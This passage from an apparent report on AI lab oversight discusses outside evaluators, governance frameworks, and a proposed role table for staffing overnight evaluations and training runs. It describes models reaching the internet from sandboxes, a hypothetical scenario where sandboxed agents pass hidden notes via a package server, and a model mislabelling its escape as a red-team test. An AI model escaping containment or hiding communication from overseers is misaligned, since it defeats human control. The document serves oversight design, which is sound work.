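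METR itself makes one of the more serious criticisms of the arrangement. It took no payment, but its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and it knew that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these considerations affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An unpaid evaluator can therefore still be under pressure, because it could lose access. METR's disclosure lets readers allow for this pressure, but they can't tell which sentences it changed.

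Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, on what look like considerably better terms. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. By 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report on these incidents, but one may have been published without being listed, because the list also omitted the Hugging Face report, which METR had published in August.

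### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator works inside a laboratory for weeks or months but remains employed by another organisation. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Arrangements with METR and Apollo Research soon followed.

METR's staff at Anthropic have access much like an employee's, while OpenAI limits which employees Apollo's staff can talk to without involving the company. That limit could matter a great deal in a case like the one in May, when one team had seen something the security leaders hadn't heard about, because an evaluator who can't talk freely to that team may never learn which logs to check, even with access to all of them.

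It is less clear whom the evaluators report to inside the laboratory and how much they may publish. In an earlier exercise, in early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's staff received a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May and two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the autumn. Outsiders with privileged access do publish, then, but readers can't tell from a published review who had final say over its contents.

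Neither company appears to have given embedded evaluators the authority to stop a run. Employee-level access wouldn't include that authority by default, since many employees don't have it. An evaluator who saw the odd request at two in the morning could tell someone, and perhaps write about it months later, but the laboratory would still decide whether to stop the run.

### Whether outsiders should share the work

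The incidents at Irregular are a good argument against giving evaluators operational duties. Irregular was an outside tester, but it also built and hosted the test environments, so when the environments failed, it had to investigate its own work. The other companies involved were its customers, and it withheld its account until they had commented publicly. An embedded evaluator who approved a run's network rules would be in a similar position. If the rules turned out to be wrong, a report on the incident would have to cover the evaluator's own mistake, and the public would have lost an independent witness.

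Giving outsiders operational duties also creates security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator's account inside a laboratory could also be stolen, and the thief would do more damage if the account could change network rules than if it could only read logs.

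Outsiders can be useful without any such duties. While gathering transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its July search had missed. It then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. METR hadn't begun its investigation, but Anthropic had looked again because METR was going to. This is one case, and Anthropic might have found the incident anyway, but diffusion of responsibility would predict the opposite.

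Still, an evaluator without a specific task may end up only watching. At ten minutes each, METR's six embedded staff would need about 98 working weeks to read Anthropic's 141,006 runs, and a single break-in could take a model more than ten hours. Outsiders also tend to find problems only where they are looking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Models from the same four laboratories reached the internet through Irregular's environments, and the January break-in had already happened when METR did the assessment. But the assessment covered the companies' internal use of agents, so METR had no particular reason to examine a contractor's network settings.

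A specific task is different from an operational duty, though. The METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring was trying to get past it and wasn't responsible for running it. According to METR, the employee found several new vulnerabilities, and one person each from METR and Redwood did the same during a three-week exercise at OpenAI in the autumn. An embedded evaluator could also try to reach the internet from a sandbox that the laboratory had declared sealed. The laboratory's staff would still have to do their own check first, and the evaluator would be judging their work rather than sharing it.

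The authority to stop a run is harder to classify. A range safety officer can end a rocket's flight without having helped to launch it, so the authority doesn't have to compromise an evaluator's independence. But the officer's organisation controls the launch site, whereas METR is in a laboratory by invitation. If worries about future access influenced how METR worded a report, they could easily weigh more on an evaluator deciding whether to halt an expensive training run. The decision would be easier if the contract stated when to stop, and if the laboratory couldn't end the arrangement over a stop that turned out to be unnecessary.

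## Assigning roles in a training run, a red-team exercise and an evaluation

A contract can specify when an outside evaluator may stop a run. When a laboratory's own staff may do so depends on company policy and on the rules the company has agreed to follow. The published policies and rules are fairly clear about who approves a model, but include much less about who watches a particular run at a given time.

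### Who approves and who watches

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits a company to defining who, at every level of the organisation, is responsible for severe, large-scale risks. The company can give a board committee oversight and make executives, such as the head of research, responsible for the risks their work creates. Those executives delegate parts of this responsibility to operational managers. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, monitors how well the company manages risk and must not also run research or product development. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, assure the board that the arrangements are adequate.

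This resembles the "three lines of defence", a scheme that banks and other large companies use. Operating teams manage the risks of what they build, risk functions advise and challenge them, and internal audit examines both. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett applied the scheme to AI companies in 2022 and argued that it could expose risks nobody was covering. It also assigns some of the checking to people who aren't responsible for a launch.

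But dividing a company into departments doesn't determine who reads the network log overnight. The most junior person the Code describes is a manager who oversees a research domain or a product, which could easily include hundreds of runs. The executive in the Code's "monitoring" role monitors the company's procedures, not the model.

Anthropic gives more duties to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, the officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. Staff can also report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and reports about the officer's own conduct go to at least one board member. The policy's governance section doesn't assign anyone to watch a given run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the monitoring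 of training and evaluations as "asynchronous", meaning that review happens after the model acts and doesn't hold up its actions.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do, and its leadership makes the final decision. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly assigned internal councils to review and approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability.

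OpenAI's newer rules, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), come closest to covering a live run. They include the half-hour pause rule and require monitoring of reinforcement learning training and of evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. But the pause rule gives the duty to pause to three teams without naming a person in any of them.

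A public policy is probably the wrong place for a night rota, and laboratories may well have internal ones. A one-page table of roles could instead go in a training run's safety documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

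### A table for one night

In the overnight hacking evaluation described earlier, the same four people are watching the two hundred sandboxes, and the head of research may drop in. A fifth person, an infrastructure engineer, checks the configuration that afternoon and goes home. In the table below, "scope" means a written page listing the addresses the sandboxes may contact and what they may send or fetch.

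| Role | Task | Information | Acts when | May do without asking | Hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge (engineer) | Answers for the run until it ends | The scope, and who holds each role | Two sandboxes are involved, anything reaches the internet, or an event stays unexplained for 15 minutes | Stop the run; restart it if the responder agrees | To a named deputy, with open questions in writing |
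| Operator (safety researcher) | Restarts failed tasks and reads flagged transcripts | The tasks and transcripts | The model does something the task doesn't explain | Pause any sandbox | To the person in charge |
| Configuration checker (infrastructure engineer) | Tries to get out of an empty sandbox | The scope, but not the engineer's own findings | A forbidden connection works | Block the start | Written result before nine o'clock |
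| On-call responder (security engineer) | Compares traffic with the scope and answers alerts | The scope and the monitor's record of false alarms | One sandbox causes a second unexplained event | Pause any sandbox; stop the run if the person in charge doesn't answer within five minutes | To a named colleague, with the count so far |
| Outside evaluator | Tests the containment after the laboratory has, then assesses how staff handle the night | The scope, the alerts and access to staff | Something looks outside the scope | Pause any sandbox | Notes to her own organisation |
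| Observers (head of research, visitors) | None | The responder's name, and a copy of the log on a separate screen | Something looks odd | Tell the responder; pause any sandbox | They announce when they leave |

The table's columns follow the parts of a role set out earlier, and everyone named in it also has to accept their role. The configuration checker and the responder are different people because someone who found the network sealed at 4 p.m. has a reason to believe at 3 a.m. that it still is. Anyone in the room may pause one sandbox, but only the responder is required to do so when a stated condition is met.

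The head of research outranks everybody but has no task. If she wants to make decisions that night, she has to announce that she is taking over as person in charge, and the engineer has to confirm it. The captain of the *Greeneville* never made such an announcement when he began dictating courses to his officer of the deck.

### Three in the morning, with and without the table

At 3:02, sandbox 112 sends a file to the server that supplies software packages. The server's address is on the permitted list, but the tasks only require sandboxes to download from it.

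**Without the table**, the monitor posts an alert in a shared channel. The security engineer recognises the address and marks the alert as harmless. The other engineer sees that somebody has dealt with it. The safety researcher opens the transcript and finds that the model is leaving notes for other agents. She thinks this is an interesting result to write up in the morning. The outside evaluator copies the time into her notes. At 3:11, sandbox 87 downloads the file, and by 3:40 a dozen sandboxes are exchanging messages. Everyone in the room responds sensibly to what they see, but nobody stops the run, and it finishes at seven.

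**With the table**, the monitor pages the security engineer by name. According to the scope, sandboxes fetch packages and send nothing, so he counts the upload as unexplained and tells the others, "That's one from 112." After a second upload at 3:06, he pauses the sandbox at 3:07 and tells the engineer, while the safety researcher reads the note aloud from the transcript. Sandbox 87 downloads the file at 3:11. Two sandboxes are now involved, which is one of the engineer's conditions for stopping, so she stops the run at 3:12. It stays stopped until she and the security engineer agree on what happened and how to prevent it.

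This comparison makes the table look better than it should, because whoever wrote the scope happened to think about the direction of traffic. If the page had listed only addresses, the security engineer could have cleared the upload as quickly as he did without it. The run would then have depended on the safety researcher telling him about the note, a task the table also assigns to her but can't guarantee she will do.

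The ten minutes are invented too, although some real figures suggest where a team can save time. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitors took up to 15 minutes to flag that a model had reached the internet. In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a system that can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order, without relying on each project to build its own off switch. If the teams used the full half-hour the pause rule allows, about 46 minutes could pass between the escape and the stop, about two-thirds of it spent waiting for people to act. A faster off switch would save at most 35 seconds, while a person who already knows the condition for stopping could save almost half an hour.

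### Which parts have evidence behind them

Nobody has published a trial of a role table like this in an AI laboratory. The evidence for its parts comes from other settings and varies widely in strength.

| Feature | Basis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a particular person and getting their agreement | Evidence | In Moriarty's staged thefts, people who had agreed to watch a radio noticed and intervened more. They were guarding a blanket on a beach, not a log. |
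| Telling each person what they missed | Evidence | In Cymek's 2018 experiment, expecting individual feedback removed the loss from shared monitoring. |
| Saying counts aloud before a hand-over | Some evidence | Simulated resuscitation teams passed on fewer errors when they had already put the information into the form they would need. |
| A person in charge who doesn't operate | Weak evidence | Leaders who joined in the physical work led less well in 20 real resuscitations, but other differences could explain this. |
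| An independent configuration check | Mostly judgement | The arithmetic favours it, but the large hospital study saw too few independent checks to measure their effect. |
| Written conditions for stopping | Judgement | Nuclear plants rely on them, and nobody can count the accidents they prevented. |
| A pause that anyone may use | Judgement | Toyota's cord and the volunteer's dilemma make it plausible. |
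| An outside evaluator with no operating duties | Judgement | Irregular's position in 2026 shows the conflict of interest, but nobody has compared arrangements. |

The title "person in charge" would be the hardest to justify on its own. Designating a leader alone didn't help the resuscitation teams, so a laboratory that copies only the role names from the table has little reason to expect a benefit.

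### A training run that lasts for weeks

An overnight evaluation can keep the same team from start to finish, but a three-week training run with three shifts a day has 62 hand-overs. If a team member notices something odd on the first shift, and each hand-over has a 2 per cent chance of losing it, the chance that anyone on the last shift still knows about it is about 29 per cent (0.98⁶²). Longer conversations at each hand-over would help, but a list of open questions would help more, if each question has an owner who keeps it until somebody answers it, whatever shift they are on. The run also needs a leader for each shift and one person in charge throughout.

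According to one of the recitals introducing the European Commission's chapter, information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company notices. At OpenAI in July, the responders who rebuilt the package server wiped the message board from it. Whoever is responsible for an open question should therefore also save the evidence.

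Responsibility for noticing gradual change is harder to assign to a shift. Suppose one transcript in a thousand contains an attempt at unauthorised communication, and the rate rises by 5 per cent a day. With three shifts a day, each sees a rise of about 1.6 per cent over the one before, which nobody would notice, yet after three weeks the rate has nearly tripled. If the run stops only for a sudden jump, it will continue to the end, whereas if it stops when the rate reaches twice that of the first day, it will stop on about day 15. Somebody has to be responsible for comparing the current rate with the first day's, and it should probably be a person who isn't on shift, because those who watch the run every day get used to the rise.

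The Code's "trigger points" are natural moments for that comparison. Companies commit to light evaluations at these points throughout a model's life, and may define them by time, computing used or stage of development. A laboratory could give each trigger point a named reviewer and let the run continue past it only after that person approves, so that a forgotten review would stop the run.

Pausing a training run usually loses less work than people fear, since engineers regularly save the model's parameters and can resume from the last saved copy. The idle cluster still costs money, but delaying the pause may be worse, because further training can strengthen whatever the model has started to do.

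### A red-team exercise, where the attacks are deliberate

During a red-team exercise, the red team is the most likely cause of a strange event, but also the most dangerous one to assume. If it causes 95 of every 100 strange events, a responder who always attributes them to the exercise will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every real fault.

During a red-team exercise, the responder needs someone who can tell him whether an odd event is a planned attack. Organisers of military and security exercises often appoint a controller who knows the plan but takes neither side. The red team registers each attack with the controller beforehand, including its target and time window. When the responder sees something odd, he asks the controller whether it is on the register. If it isn't, or if the controller doesn't answer within a few minutes, he treats it as real. The controller should confirm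 only attacks that match the register exactly, because a planned attack that has reached the wrong system is a real fault.

Exercises also need a phrase that signals a real emergency. British and Commonwealth forces say "no duff" over the radio for this purpose. A laboratory's red-teamers improvise and may be the first to realise that an attack has affected something outside the exercise, so they should have such a phrase and the right to stop the exercise with it.

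Registering a red-team exercise becomes difficult when it never ends. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape their containment and contact agents that are supposed to be isolated from them. This should find weaknesses faster than an occasional human exercise. But any alarm could then be part of the exercise, and no controller could record every attempt by hand. The system that launches the attacks would have to label them automatically, in a place the attacking models can't write to. Otherwise a model that had really escaped could label its own activity as part of the test.

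### Staff and false stops

Having a named responder at every hour adds the most staff. Four of the people in the table would be there anyway, and the infrastructure engineer's check takes perhaps half an hour. But a week has 168 hours, so one responder post needs at least four people working 40 hours each, and more like five or six allowing for holidays and illness. One responder can cover several runs at once, although each run adds alerts.

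Six responders would be a small addition to what laboratories already spend on oversight. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Staffing every run this way would still be wasteful. A test of a model's spelling, for example, doesn't need a configuration checker. Filling every role in the table makes sense when safeguards are off, when the model can run code or when a sandbox failure could affect outsiders. For less dangerous runs, one engineer can be both operator and person in charge, with a responder on call.

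Unnecessary stops also waste time, but how much depends on what people stop. If staff needlessly pause ten sandboxes for ten minutes each, they lose 100 of the night's 120,000 sandbox-minutes, or less than a tenth of a per cent. If they needlessly stop the whole run, they lose the night. Suppose that in 200 nights a team stops ten runs needlessly and one to prevent an escape. The ten lost nights are worth it if the escape would have done more harm to the laboratory and everyone else than losing those nights did.

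OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of how much work an escape can disrupt. After the September incident, the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That is a greater loss than ten nights of one evaluation, even without counting harm to outsiders. However, OpenAI paused training even though its monitors had caught the escape quickly, so a fast stop won't necessarily save those days. A team that has too many false stops should change its stopping conditions during the day, between runs, because someone who loosens them in the middle of the night will be tired and will want the run to finish.

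### The person whose name is in the table

A named responder is also easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Two of her cases were the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France 447.

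Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", and apply their model to a death in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. It also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little to keep them attentive while the car drove itself. The driver's role was clearly defined, but the company had her do alone a task that people do badly.

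The security engineer could end up in the same position. If he dismisses the one alert that mattered, the table will show that the duty was his, but also what he knew and what he was allowed to do. If the page gave him no way to tell an upload from a download, the person who wrote it bears some of the responsibility. Ryan and colleagues argue that defining everyone's role early can protect engineers from unfair blame, because they can show that they did their part. This works only if the table includes the people who set the monitor's threshold, the number of alerts per person and the deadline. If it lists only the night staff, they will still be a crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions.

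Blame also affects what people report. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarises a workshop at which Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. The management scholar Amy Edmondson listed fear of seeming incompetent, or negative, among the barriers to raising a concern. A responder who expects trouble for every false stop has both reasons to stay quiet. Protection from retaliation is a start, and the Code counts it as one sign of a healthy risk culture, along with anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. But the responder would probably learn more from seeing how the first colleague who stops a run unnecessarily is treated.

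### Roles that exist only on paper

The surgical checklist in Ontario shows how easily staff can complete a form without changing what they do. Company structures can also change faster than the documents that refer to them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among other teams, though OpenAI denied disbanding it. Whichever account is right, a table that assigns a task to "Preparedness" would leave the night staff unsure whom to call, which is a good reason to list people by name.

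Five minutes of practice at nine o'clock would reveal many roles that exist only on paper. Each person tells the others what would make them act. The security engineer then pauses an empty sandbox and the engineer stops a dummy run, using the accounts they will have that night. If either of them lacks permission, or the stop button halts only half the machines, they find out before it matters. The Hope Creek crew skipped the part of their briefing about what to do if something went wrong, so the team should also rehearse at least one fault.

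### A test with planted faults

A laboratory could test at little risk whether the table works for its own staff. It would plant harmless faults in real evaluations and compare nights when the team has the table with nights when it doesn't.

1. A controller outside the team prepares the faults. A script might contact an outside-looking address that the laboratory owns, or upload a meaningless file to the package server. Some faults should trigger the monitor and others should not.
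2. A computer assigns teams at random to work with or without the table for several weeks. Switching every night would be a mistake, since people who had used the table on Monday would remember it on Tuesday.
3. Every team has the same number of people, the same monitor and the same written scope. Otherwise the laboratory would be testing extra staff or better information along with the roles.
4. The controller records whether anybody noticed each fault, whether they told a colleague, when they paused the sandbox and when they stopped the run if the fault called for it. The controller also counts false stops.
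5. Staff treat every fault as real. The controller reveals that a fault was planted only after they have acted, or after a fixed time if nobody does.

The last rule matters most for safety. If people could first ask whether an odd event was planted, they would learn that such events usually are, and might dismiss a real escape.

If teams catch 60 per cent of planted faults without the table and 80 per cent with it, the test would need about 80 faults in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way, which is larger than the effect. Faults handled by the same team aren't fully independent, so 80 is a minimum. Laboratories could pool their results if they agreed to plant the same kinds of fault.

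Adding a third group, in which one engineer works alone with written conditions for stopping, would make the test more informative. In Austin's experiments, a prior commitment changed the behaviour of people sitting alone. If the lone engineer with conditions does as well as the team with the table, the written conditions probably account for most of the benefit, and the laboratory could assign one engineer instead of four.

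Knowing about the test will change how people behave. At the National Academies workshop, Tara Behrend of Michigan State University described students in an AI-based surgical training programme who performed unnaturally because they feared that the system would record their mistakes. The controller should therefore tell each person privately what they missed, so that they still benefit from individual feedback, and give managers only the totals for each group. Staff will still be more alert than usual. If this improves both groups' performance equally, the comparison between them will still be valid, but detection rates will be higher than on an ordinary night.

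The result would be easier to explain if the laboratory recorded noticing, reporting and stopping separately. If the teams without the table notice just as many faults but stop later, they seem to lack the authority to stop or clear conditions for stopping, and more observers wouldn't help. If they notice fewer faults, sharing the watch may be making them less attentive. If both groups miss the same faults, such as every upload to a permitted address, the laboratory needs a better scope or a better monitor, and reassigning people will achieve very little.
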